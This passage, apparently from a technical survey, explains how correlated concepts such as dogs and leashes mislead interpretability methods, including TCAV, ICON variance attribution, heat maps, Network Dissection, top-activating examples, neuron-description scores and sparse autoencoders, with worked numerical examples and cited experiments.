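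*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness. When a concept has no real effect, S is close to zero, and small changes in the vector can reverse the sign of S. Using more images makes the vector more stable, but the sign can still be random. The paper replaces each yes-or-no vote with Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α controls how sharply the vote changes around zero. An image with S near zero then contributes about one half.

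One of their settings for α turns the vote into an estimated probability that the true sensitivity is positive. For the leash vector, this probability would approach 1 as the number of photographs grew. That result would be correct, because the model is sensitive to **v** + 0.8**u**, but it would be wrong to call that vector "leash".

### Red triangles

The synthetic red triangles described earlier come from Elements, a dataset by Nicolson and colleagues. Each image contains four objects, drawn from three colours, four shapes and three textures.

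In the first version, where colour and shape were independent, only the "striped" and "triangle" vectors had high TCAV scores for "striped triangles" in several layers. In the second version, where only triangles could be red, "red" scored high too, even though the cosine similarity between the "red" and "triangle" vectors was only slightly positive. TCAV's reliance on signs may explain why this weak association had a clear effect.

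The appendices show that the probe images changed along with the training images. To fit the "red" vector, the researchers used images with four red objects whose shapes and textures "occur within the dataset", and took the negative images from the same dataset. In the second version, every object in the "red" images was therefore a triangle. If all permitted combinations of colour and shape were equally common, a third of the objects in the negative images were triangles. A difference of means would then include two thirds of the triangle direction, even if the model represented colour and shape separately.

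The third version is even less informative about the model. Red and triangle always appeared together, so the "red" and "triangle" images all showed four red triangles. Any network would give nearly the same vector for both concepts, so the high cosine similarity follows from the probe images alone.

The second network's perfect record on striped triangles shows that it did not need red to identify them. Nicolson and colleagues take this as evidence that it did not use red, but the dataset had no red squares, circles or plus signs, so the test could not show whether red made the network more likely to report a triangle.

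Suppose a network adds 1 point for a triangle and 0.6 for red, and reports a triangle when the total exceeds 0.5. It classifies every object in the second version correctly, because green and blue triangles get 1 point, red triangles get 1.6 and all other permitted objects get 0. It would mistake a red square for a triangle, but the second version contains none. A high score for red would be correct for this network, because it does use red.

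The experiment shows that a researcher who takes probe images from a correlated dataset can get a high score for an irrelevant concept, but it doesn't establish how much of the score comes from the model. Two further tests would help. One is to fit the "red" vector for the second network on images from the first version, which would remove the correlation from the probe data. The other is to show the second network striped red squares, which would test whether it uses red.

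Photographs used as probe images can also introduce a correlation. In an ImageNet network, the concepts most similar to "sidewalk" were bicycle, road and hedge. Nicolson and colleagues point out that many of the hedges in the example images stood next to a road or path.

### Skin lesions and the choice of negative images

Their medical example shows how much the results depend on the images without the concept. They trained a network to detect melanoma and examined 12 clinical concepts, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, using expert labels from another skin-lesion dataset. They also labelled three possible confounds themselves (rulers, dark corners and dark borders). Each concept had 70 example images.

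With random images as negatives, the classifiers for the medical concepts were only 50–65% accurate. Using images in which an expert had marked the structure as absent raised this to 60–75%, while classifiers for the possible confounds reached 80–90%. But the medical classifiers trained with the expert-labeled negatives produced odd vectors. The vector for regular vascular structures was most similar to the one for irregular vascular structures, with a cosine of 0.11, and had zero or negative similarity to every other concept.

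Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the similarity arose because the two concepts shared a negative set, and conclude that the vectors do not represent the concepts in their labels. More simply, regular and irregular structures are both vascular, so comparing either with images that have no vascular structures yields a vector that partly represents their presence. Comparing regular structures directly with irregular ones would remove the shared part. Kim and colleagues proposed these relative vectors for similar concepts, such as brown and black hair.

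This was hard to detect from the TCAV scores. Many were consistent across layers, and irregular structures had high scores for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. The scores were also similar with either set of negatives, although Nicolson and colleagues consider neither set of vectors good enough to interpret. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that the vector represents the intended concept.

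The classifiers for rulers were accurate, but the score from one layer suggested that a ruler made a melanoma prediction more likely, and the score from another suggested the opposite. The classifiers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. A concept's position can also be a confound. The "dark borders" vector was concentrated at the top of the image, and randomly flipping the example images improved its accuracy.

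### Dividing a layer's variance

TCAV and ordinary probes examine one concept at a time. Rane and colleagues instead consider all the labelled concepts together, along with the outcome, which is the correct class or value that the model should predict. Their method, ICON, divides the variance of a layer's activations among them in five steps:

1. Rescale every label and every activation value to have the same variance.
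2. Find a weighted sum of the labels and a weighted sum of the activation values that have the largest possible covariance.
3. Subtract what this pair accounts for and look for another, stopping when a new pair would explain less than 1% of the total squared covariance.
4. Within each pair, rank the labels by the size of their weights. Credit the first label with all the variance it can explain in the activation sum, and each later label only with what it adds.
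5. Convert the credits to shares of the layer's total variance, and report the rest as unexplained.

Suppose an activation value depends only on dogs and has a correlation of 0.9 with the dog label. If the dog and leash labels have a correlation of 0.8, the activation's correlation with the leash label is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Taken separately, the dog label explains 81% of the activation's variance (0.9²) and the leash label explains 52% (0.72²). ICON ranks dogs first and assigns them the full 81%. It correctly assigns leashes zero because they explain no additional variance.

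### A simulation with known causes

Rane and colleagues tested ICON on ToyBrains, a simulator that draws small images of coloured shapes from a known set of causes. They created 100 concepts. Fifteen affected the image, and two of those also affected the outcome. Another 60 did not affect the image but were correlated with a concept that did, at a strength of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. They measured each concept's correct importance as the share of a layer's variance that came from changing that concept in the simulator.

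The study trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 of the concepts. The error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the estimated and correct shares. For example, an estimate of 50% and 50% when the correct shares are 60% and 40% has an error of 0.1.

| Layer | ICON's error | Best rival's error |
|---|---|---|
| Second layer before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Last layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
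| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

ICON was clearly better at the two inner layers but not at the output, which is a single number and easier to analyse with ordinary regression. The comparison is somewhat unfair to probes and TCAV. Their scores are not shares of variance, so part of their error comes from a difference in scale.

The effect of co-occurrence is clearer in the importance each method gave to concepts that had none. As the correlation between such a concept and a real cause rose from 0 to 0.6, this false importance grew by a factor of 8 to 12 for linear probes but only 1.0 to 1.2 for ICON. ICON's error at the last inner layer also stayed near 0.20 when the list of concepts grew from 5 to 100, while the errors of the other methods rose to between 0.40 and 0.85.

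However, the simulation suits ICON's method of giving all the shared variance to the strongest concept. The real causes were independent of each other, and every misleading concept was an imperfect copy of a real cause and had no importance of its own. The simulation did not include two correlated concepts that both affect the image.

### Auditing a model for an artifact it never saw

In the melanoma model trained on images without the artificial lens, the linear probe's score for the lens reached 12% on the auditing data (the data used to examine a model for shortcuts). An equal split among the 18 labels would give each about 6%. On the same data, ICON's score stayed below 1% in the last two layers, while scores based on TCAV stayed high and varied erratically.

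Rane and colleagues ran a similar test with two artifacts. They used a model whose training data had the lens in 40% of melanoma images and contained no timestamps. They then added a timestamp to some of the images with a lens. As the correlation between timestamp and lens rose from 0.32 to 0.95, the probe's score for the timestamp also rose. TCAV with difference-of-means vectors stayed at about 9%, while TCAV with classifier weights varied between 0.5% and 11% across auditing datasets. ICON again stayed below 1%.

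These percentages leave out the unexplained variance, which was about 80% or more in the inner layers, so the labels covered only a small part of what those layers represented. A concept's share of the variance also doesn't measure how much it affects accuracy. In the model trained with the lens in 90% of melanoma images, the lens made up 43% of the explained variance at the output, but adding it to the test images raised balanced accuracy by only 7 percentage points.

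The tests give stronger evidence that ICON avoids false alarms than that it catches real shortcuts. Whenever the auditing data had strong correlations, the correct score was zero, so a method that gives little credit to weaker correlates will do well. When the models did use the lens, its correlation with melanoma in the auditing data was only 0.30. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ICON would find a real shortcut in strongly correlated data.

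### Checks on brain scans

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to two brain-scan models without knowing in advance which concepts the models used. The first distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the model's output mainly to sex, while a probe also gave high scores to body mass index, a history of addiction and other concepts. A new model trained on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated was only 53.3% accurate. Most of the original model's advantage over guessing therefore depended on that correlation, which is consistent with ICON's result.

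The second model predicted a person's age. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its output to age, less than 1% to the other concepts together, and left about 22% unexplained. The probe ranked employment status second, after age, which is unsurprising because older people are more likely to have retired.

The researchers checked these results on the eight concepts that either method ranked highest. For six of them, they could select people among whom the concept was no longer correlated with age, and the model's error did not change significantly for any of the six. They could not do this for employment status because some age groups had no retired people. A second test checked whether the prediction was related to each concept after accounting for age and the other seven concepts. It was related to three, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age. Employment status was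 not one of them.

### Which concept gets the shared variance

When two concepts are correlated, part of the variance could be due to either, and the auditing data can't be used to determine which. Rane and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their rule as a convention that reduces false alarms. The rule can give a misleading answer when the model uses both concepts.

Suppose the dog and leash labels are each rescaled to a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8, and an activation value is 0.6 times the dog label plus 0.5 times the leash label. The table compares ICON's rule with three standard alternatives. The last row shows the share each concept would have if dogs and leashes varied independently.

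| Way of assigning variance | Dog | Leash |
|---|---|---|
| Each label on its own | 92% | 88% |
| Only what the other label cannot explain | 12% | 8% |
| Average over both orders (Shapley value) | 52% | 48% |
| Strongest label first (ICON) | 92% | 8% |
| Dogs and leashes varied independently | 59% | 41% |

ICON makes the leash look almost irrelevant, although the model uses it nearly as much as the dog. If the weights were 0.5 for the dog and 0.6 for the leash, the result would reverse to 8% for the dog and 92% for the leash. A small difference between models, or a sampling error in a small auditing dataset, could change which concept a researcher calls the shortcut.

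ICON divides variance between the outcome and the other concepts by the same rule. If "dog" in the table were melanoma and "leash" were the lens, ICON would attribute almost all the variance to melanoma and understate the model's use of the lens, which is a serious shortcut.

Poor labels can make ICON credit a concept that the model doesn't use. Suppose an activation value represents dogs perfectly, but a random 20% of the dog labels are wrong. The activation then has a correlation of only 0.6 with the dog labels, compared with 0.8 with the leash labels if those are accurate. ICON would rank the leash first and credit it with 64% of the variance, leaving 6% for the dog. An error rate of 20% is plausible, since de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that 18.2% of the bird labels they checked were wrong. Leaving "dog" off the list of concepts would have much the same effect. The leash would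 still get 64%, and the only sign of a problem would be that 36% of the variance was unexplained.

Balanced auditing data remove the ambiguity between correlated concepts. If dogs and leashes are uncorrelated in the auditing images, all four ways of assigning variance in the table give 59% and 41%. Accurate labels for a few hundred such images may be more useful than a better rule for dividing the variance. When balanced images aren't available, applying several rules to the same data at least shows how much the result depends on the rule.

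## Heat maps and the examples that activate a unit

The methods described so far start from a concept that a researcher has named and labelled, but two other common methods start from the model. A heat map shows which parts of an image affect the model's answer. A list of top examples shows which inputs most strongly activate one unit (a single neuron or channel in a layer). In both cases a person has to decide what the bright regions or the examples have in common, and co-occurring concepts can make a wrong interpretation seem obvious.

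### What a gradient map can show

The simplest heat map gives pixel i the brightness

Mᵢ = |∂F/∂xᵢ|,

where F is the model's output for a class, such as "dog", and xᵢ is the pixel's value. The formula measures how fast the output changes when that pixel changes slightly.

A bright patch on a dog's neck in a heat map shows that the output is sensitive to that region, but not which property of the region matters. The map would look much the same whether the network responded to the leash, the collar or the fur. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) calls this the difference between "where" and "what", and points out that people have to guess the "what". The map is most useful when the confound and the object are in different places, as with a bird and the sky.

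The gradient can also miss something the model uses. Suppose the output equals x but is capped at 1, and x is currently 2. A small change in x has no effect, so the gradient is 0, although reducing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients, a variant of the method, averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies it by the total change in x. In this example, the average gradient is 0.5 and x changes by 2, which gives the correct effect of 1. Another variant, Grad-CAM, uses the last convolutional layer, where each channel is a coarse map of the image. It weights each channel by its average gradient and adds the weighted channels together.

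Some bright pixels in a heat map may be suppressors, which help the model only by cancelling noise. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) tests for this with synthetic images whose relevant pixels are known.

### Pasting objects into scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, tested heat maps against a known answer by pasting ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. Each of the 100 combinations had 1,000 images, so objects and scenes were independent. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

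Without the objects, the first network's accuracy fell to 9.7%, about chance, while the second network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. A heat map should therefore highlight a pasted dog much more for the first network than for the second. Of the heat-map methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference. Guided backpropagation, which passes only positive gradients back through the network, tended to give similar maps even when the object's importance had changed.

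They also trained scene classifiers on data in which dogs co-occurred with some scenes. When only bamboo forests contained dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. Accuracy fell by 14 to 21 points when up to six of the ten classes contained dogs, and by at most 2 points when seven or more did. Grad-CAM and TCAV followed this pattern most closely. The conditions favoured TCAV, because its "dog" vector came from comparing scenes with and without a pasted dog, and the dogs were equally common in every kind of scene.

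In their most worrying test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it barely changed the network's output. Most methods still gave the dog's region much more importance than the scene it covered, in over 80% of images. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM were the exceptions. But a nearly unchanged output doesn't prove that the network ignored the dog. Some of the dog's pixels may have raised the output while others lowered it by about the same amount. Yang and Kim counted only the positive contributions, so some of the high scores for the dog's region could be correct.

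### A model that learned the background

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) tested for the opposite error, a heat map that misses a confound. They trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then distinguished sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in images without animals, so it had learned the backgrounds.

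One study used structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated noise, to compare 15 kinds of heat map with an ideal one that highlighted only the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. All 15 scored 0.78 or more against a second ideal map, but this map was weighted by each method's own map of the empty background, so part of the agreement comes from comparing a method with itself. One of the two methods that scored below 0.08 in the first comparison, at 0.075, had the highest score in the second, at 0.98.

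Most of the maps did show the background, but this did not always lead people to reject the model. In a study with 54 participants, most of those who saw maps from a model with a spurious background said that the maps did not highlight what they had expected. Yet some still recommended selling the model. Their median rating for whether it should be sold was 2 or 3 out of 5, depending on the type of map, compared with 3 or 4 for a normal model.

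### A signal nobody suspects

The researchers in that experiment knew which confound to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user doesn't know. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

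They checked each model by adding the signal to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% switched to the class with the signal, they called the model spurious. If fewer than 10% switched, whatever the signal and class, they called it normal.

The table shows how closely heat maps for images with a tag resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The first number in each cell is for the spurious model and the second is for the normal one. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

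| Heat map | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The second numbers are nearly as high as the first, so although the maps seem to find the tag, someone who saw a bright tag could not tell whether the model relied on it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the model that did not rely on it.

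The absolute values are hard to interpret because two mostly black pictures have a high SSIM whatever their bright spots show. The normal models may also have responded slightly to the tag, since they had never seen one in training and up to 10% of their answers could change. Neither point explains why the two models look so similar.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' maps on images without the signal, which may be the only images an unsuspecting user has. For the tag, three of the four methods had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42, which they class as weak. The maps therefore differed, but a user with only one model can't make this comparison, and a difference wouldn't reveal that a tag was the cause. For the blurred background, none of the methods worked reliably, even on images with the blur. A heat map shows locations, so it is poorly suited to showing blur, which is a property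 of a region.

The other two kinds of explanation also depended on a good guess about the spurious signal. When the researchers tested for each signal, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, and it gave no false alarms. The scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ significantly between the spurious and normal models, so they did not reveal the problem.

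The third method ranks training examples by how much each influences the model's error on a given test image. When the test image had the signal, a spurious model's top examples contained more images with the signal. But those images also belonged to the predicted class, so a standard quality score, the share of top examples from the correct class, can make a spurious model look better. The user also has to choose a test image that contains the signal.

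In a study with 200 people, the researchers told only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| Explanation shown | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
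| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Heat maps and TCAV made uninformed participants somewhat more cautious about the spurious model, but only informed participants with TCAV rejected it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown signals. Its test also compares spurious models with normal ones, so it measures whether the explanations contain information about the signal, but recognising the problem from a single model is harder.

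### Tests since 2025

Researchers still usually test heat maps with planted signals, and they now do this for sound as well. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) trained a speech-emotion classifier on recordings with added coughs. In recordings with a cough, the explanations located it with an average AUROC of 0.92. In one example, the explanation for a classifier trained on clean recordings also gave the cough a little importance. The paper describes this as reasonable, because the model had probably encountered few coughs and its scores may have shifted. The same could be true of how Adebayo and colleagues' normal models responded to the hospital tag.

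Results from older image networks may not apply to newer ones. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 methods on eight networks, including several kinds of vision transformer, which divide an image into patches and combine information across them. The ranking of methods on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. Grad-CAM and a close relative usually scored best on whether the map pointed inside a box around the object. Testing against more precise outlines showed that the box test was too easy. The benchmark used natural images without planted signals, so it doesn't measure how well the methods detect a confound.

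If a model recognises birds by the sky, a correct map should highlight the sky, but a test based on the bird's outline can penalise that map. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) therefore rejects outlines as the correct answer for natural photographs and instead places six kinds of geometric shape on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books.

According to *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025), a shortcut may appear in different places and be missing from some maps even if the model uses it consistently. The paper therefore divides each image into named segments and summarises the importance of each kind of segment across many maps. This should help with leashes if the segmentation has a "leash" category. If the segmentation counts the leash as part of the dog, the summary will attribute the leash's importance to the dog.

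*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) addresses signals that people may not be able to see, such as the features that let models predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. The method correlates the importance of image regions across models and highlights candidate regions, which a person must still interpret.

### Naming a unit by its active regions

Segment labels are also the basis of Network Dissection, the approach that Ramaswamy and colleagues used to name neurons. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, introduced it together with the Broden dataset. For each unit, it follows these steps:

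1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of these values exceed.
2. Enlarge the unit's activation map to the size of the image and mark the area above the threshold.
3. For each labelled concept, divide the area where the marked region and the concept's outline overlap by the total area that either covers, summed over the dataset. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU).
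4. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided it exceeds 0.04.

The cut-off of 0.04 is low: two regions of equal size reach it if 8% of each overlaps the other. It is low because the unit marks only a small area. If dogs cover six times as much area as the unit marks, even a unit that marks only dogs can't score above 1/6, or about 0.17.

Now suppose a unit detects leashes. It marks 1,000 blocks of pixels in total, and because its map is coarse, 400 of these fall on the dogs beside the leashes. Dogs cover 6,000 blocks in the dataset. The IoU with "dog" is

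400 / (1,000 + 6,000 − 400) = 0.06,

which is above the cut-off. If the dataset has no "leash" label and no other label does better, the method will call this unit a dog detector.

Adding a "leash" label may not fix the problem. If the leashes are thin and cover only 50 blocks, all within the marked area, their IoU is 50/1,000 = 0.05. The unit is still labeled "dog", although it marks every leash in the dataset and only a fifteenth of the dog area. If the leashes covered 200 blocks, their IoU would be 0.20 and the unit would be correctly labeled "leash".

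Bau and colleagues warn that the method is only as good as its dataset, and that a unit for an unlabelled concept will not score well. The leash unit is a worse case because it scores well enough under the wrong label. Scoring images of dogs with and without leashes separately would expose the error, since the unit would be inactive on dogs without leashes, but the IoU combines all images into one number.

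They also asked people to check the names against the 15 images that activated each unit most. Raters had judged 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of one network interpretable. For these units, the raters accepted 71% of the method's names and 91% of names written by people. This check would probably miss the leash unit too, because if most leashes are attached to dogs, most of the unit's top images contain a dog.

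### One neuron, three meanings

Top examples can mislead even without a fixed list of labels. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four text collections through BERT, a 2018 language model, and read the ten sentences that most activated each neuron. On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. On passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences began with a date and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

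This neuron was not unusual, as neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across the four collections. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top sentences for 80% of neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. But they also did so for 82% of random directions, so a clear pattern was no evidence that a neuron had a special meaning.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction within a region are therefore likely to be close together and similar in content. In the Quora dataset, the most remote 1% of sentences supplied 48% of all top examples, although the illusion persisted without them.

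Co-occurrence makes a group of activating examples easy to misread. Questions about songs, for instance, tend to contain a title in quotation marks, an artist's name and the word "meaning". If ten such questions activate a neuron, we can't tell from them alone which of these properties causes the activation, or whether any does.

Bau and colleagues had found a more encouraging result for image networks. When they randomly rotated a layer's activation space, which preserves all its information, Network Dissection found 80% fewer distinct concepts, so individual units were more interpretable than random directions. The tests differ as well as the models. Network Dissection requires a match with a fixed set of outlines, whereas a person reading ten similar sentences can choose any pattern that fits.

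To look for more general meanings, Bolukbasi and colleagues divided each collection into five equal groups by activation and counted how often a word appeared in each group. In a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23–30% of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce in four separate tests, so some directions have a meaning that holds across collections, but they are a small minority of the directions that seem meaningful in a single collection.

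### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Language models now write many unit descriptions, and researchers need a score to judge them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 such scores in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treating each description as a prediction of when the unit is active. Recall is then the share of activating inputs that match the description, and precision is the share of matching inputs that activate the unit.

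In a hypothetical set of 10,000 photographs, 1,000 show a dog, 100 show a leash and 90 show both. A unit is active on exactly the 100 leash images, 25 of which show a red leash. Three descriptions of this unit would score as follows.

| Description | Recall | Precision | AUROC | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "leash" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "dog" | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
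| "red leash" | 0.25 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

"Dog" scores well on recall and AUROC, although 910 of the 1,000 dogs don't activate the unit. Recall doesn't count these dogs. AUROC does, but they are a small share of the 9,900 inactive images, most of which show neither concept. Precision doesn't count active images that lack the concept, so "red leash" scores as well as the correct answer. Both kinds of error lower IoU and correlation.

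Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two tests. The first randomly deletes half the labels from a correct description, which makes the description too narrow. The second adds random labels until their number doubles, which makes it too broad. They considered a score usable only if it fell in both tests for more than 90% of units.

Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision–recall curve. When there were too many labels, recall never fell, and AUROC fell for only 59% of units. When there were too few, precision fell for only 46% of units. The five scores also did well on units whose function was already known, such as a classifier's outputs, where correlation was the best at ranking correct descriptions above wrong ones.

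The choice of examples matters as much as the formula. A common shortcut is to test a description on a mixture of top examples and random ones. With this sampling, correlation fell for only 60% of units in the second test, instead of almost 100%. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses a similar procedure, writing a description from a feature's top five examples and then calculating F1 on further activating examples and random negatives. For the leash unit, "dog" would have an F1 of about 0.90 on equal numbers of activating examples and random negatives, but 0.16 on all 10,000 photographs.

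Another useful control is to score a unit with a different unit's description. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) did this for features in models that control robots. One description of an object being carried had an AUROC of 0.97, but shuffled descriptions scored 0.92 on the same feature. The description was accurate but not specific, because other features on that task had similar descriptions. Averaged over 12 features, the correct descriptions scored 0.17 higher than the shuffled ones.

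Oikarinen and colleagues link spurious correlation to the too-broad case, in which the top examples all share a concept that often fails to activate the unit. Their tests show whether a score can detect this when the data contain counterexamples. In the thousand photographs from the first section, "dog" would have a correlation of 0.8 with a leash unit, which would make it look like a good description to anyone who hadn't also tried "leash". If dogs and leashes always appeared together, each of the 18 scores would be the same for both words.

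### What the top examples leave out

Each of the leash unit's top ten images from the 10,000 photographs has a 90% chance of including a dog. All ten include a dog about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), and on average only one shows a leash without a dog. The 910 photographs of dogs without leashes are the best evidence against labeling the unit "dog", but they never appear among the top images because the unit is inactive on them.

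Top examples can also create a co-occurrence that the data lack. Consider three units with these activations.

| Unit | Dog with leash | Dog alone | Leash alone | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly dog | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Mostly leash | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the combination | 1.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three units have the same top images, dogs with leashes, even if dogs and leashes occur independently in the dataset, because ranking by activation favours images with every property that raises it. Images that activate a unit moderately show which property raises its activation more, and whether either has any effect alone.

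Some recent pipelines use this information. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) gives the language model that writes the descriptions a list of image patches scored from 0 to 10 by activation, including patches in the middle of the range. However, weak activations are noisier, and *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) cautions that descriptions of low activation ranges can be ambiguous.

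Mismatched examples avoid much of that ambiguity because the researcher chooses them for their content. Twenty images of dogs without leashes and twenty of leashes without dogs would distinguish all three units in the table, whatever their activations on other images. The dataset has only ten images of leashes without dogs, so the researcher would have to find or generate ten more.

*Stranger Things* (2026) shows one way to do this. It contains 5,523 synthetic scenes that pair everyday objects with typical partners, unusual ones, or ones that never appear with them in COCO's training photographs. The scenes are for testing object detectors, but the same approach could produce images for testing units. Image generators tend to add unrequested objects, so separate detection models check each scene. Unusual scenes are discarded if they contain an extra object that often accompanies one of the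 intended objects. A generated image of a dog without a leash would need the same check.

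## Sparse autoencoders trained on correlated features

Probes, importance scores and unit labels can all pick up correlations from the examples people choose. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) seemed to offer a way around this. An SAE learns its dictionary of directions without labels, so nobody has to define "dog" in advance or collect 50 pictures of dogs. It can also learn from hundreds of millions of words of ordinary text.

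But concepts still co-occur in that text, so an SAE trained on it can mix correlated concepts even when the model represents them separately. Someone also has to name each direction afterwards, usually from its top examples, and those examples can mislead in the ways described in the previous section.

### How an SAE learns its dictionary

Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. The first half of the network, the encoder, computes how active each latent is for an activation **a**:

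**z** = ReLU(W(**a** − **c**) + **b**).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most latents can be inactive on any one input. The second half, the decoder, adds up the directions of the active latents, each multiplied by its activation:

**â** = V**z** + **c**.

The columns of V are the latents' directions, and **c** is a constant vector, the decoder bias. Training adjusts W, V, **b** and **c** to minimise

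‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty, which encourages the SAE to use few latents at a time. Some SAEs drop the penalty and keep the k largest activations, setting the others to zero.

Sparse autoencoders are trained on the assumption that each activation is a sum of a few directions from a large set that the model uses, called its true features. Researchers hope that each latent will match one true feature, but the loss doesn't require this. It measures only how closely the autoencoder reconstructs the activation and how sparsely the latents activate.

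### One latent for two features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, showed what happens when an SAE has fewer latents than the model has features. Their simplest example has one latent and two features, which here can be dogs and leashes. Suppose 30% of images show a dog without a leash, 10% show a dog with a leash, and the rest show neither. As before, the model represents dogs along **u** and leashes along **v**, at right angles.

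Suppose the encoder and decoder use the same vector, also of length 1, and have no biases. If the vector makes an angle θ with the dog direction, it equals cos θ **u** + sin θ **v**. The reconstruction is the part of the activation along this vector, and the squared error is the squared length of the rest.

| Image shows | Probability | Activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
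| Dog alone | 0.3 | **u** | sin²θ |
| Dog with leash | 0.1 | **u** + **v** | 1 − sin 2θ |

The expected loss is

0.3 sin²θ + 0.1(1 − sin 2θ).

A pure dog latent has θ = 0 and a loss of 0.10, all of it from leashes that it fails to reconstruct. Tilting the latent slightly towards **v** reconstructs part of those leashes and adds little loss on dogs without leashes, because sin²θ is close to zero for small angles. The derivative of the loss is 0.3 sin 2θ − 0.2 cos 2θ, which is zero when tan 2θ = 2/3, or θ ≈ 17°. At that angle, the latent's cosine similarity is 0.96 with the dog direction and 0.29 with the leash direction, and the loss is about 0.07.

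So the best possible solution mixes the two concepts, although the model represents them separately. The latent's activation is 0.96 for a dog alone and 1.25 for a dog with a leash. Steering with it adds about 0.3 units of leash for every unit of dog. Swapping the two probabilities, so that most dogs have leashes, increases the angle to 40°.

A sparsity penalty hardly helps. With λ = 0.1, the angle changes by less than a quarter of a degree, because the latent is active on the same images whether or not its direction includes the leash.

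### The difference of means again

Chanin and colleagues also trained single-latent SAEs with biases on four versions of this problem. In the table, feature 1 is the dog and feature 2 is the leash.

| Relation | Leash, given a dog | Leash, given no dog | Difference | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Dog only |
| Leash only with dog | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | Dog, plus about a quarter as much leash |
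| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Dog plus some leash, or dog only if the sparsity penalty is high |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Dog minus some leash |

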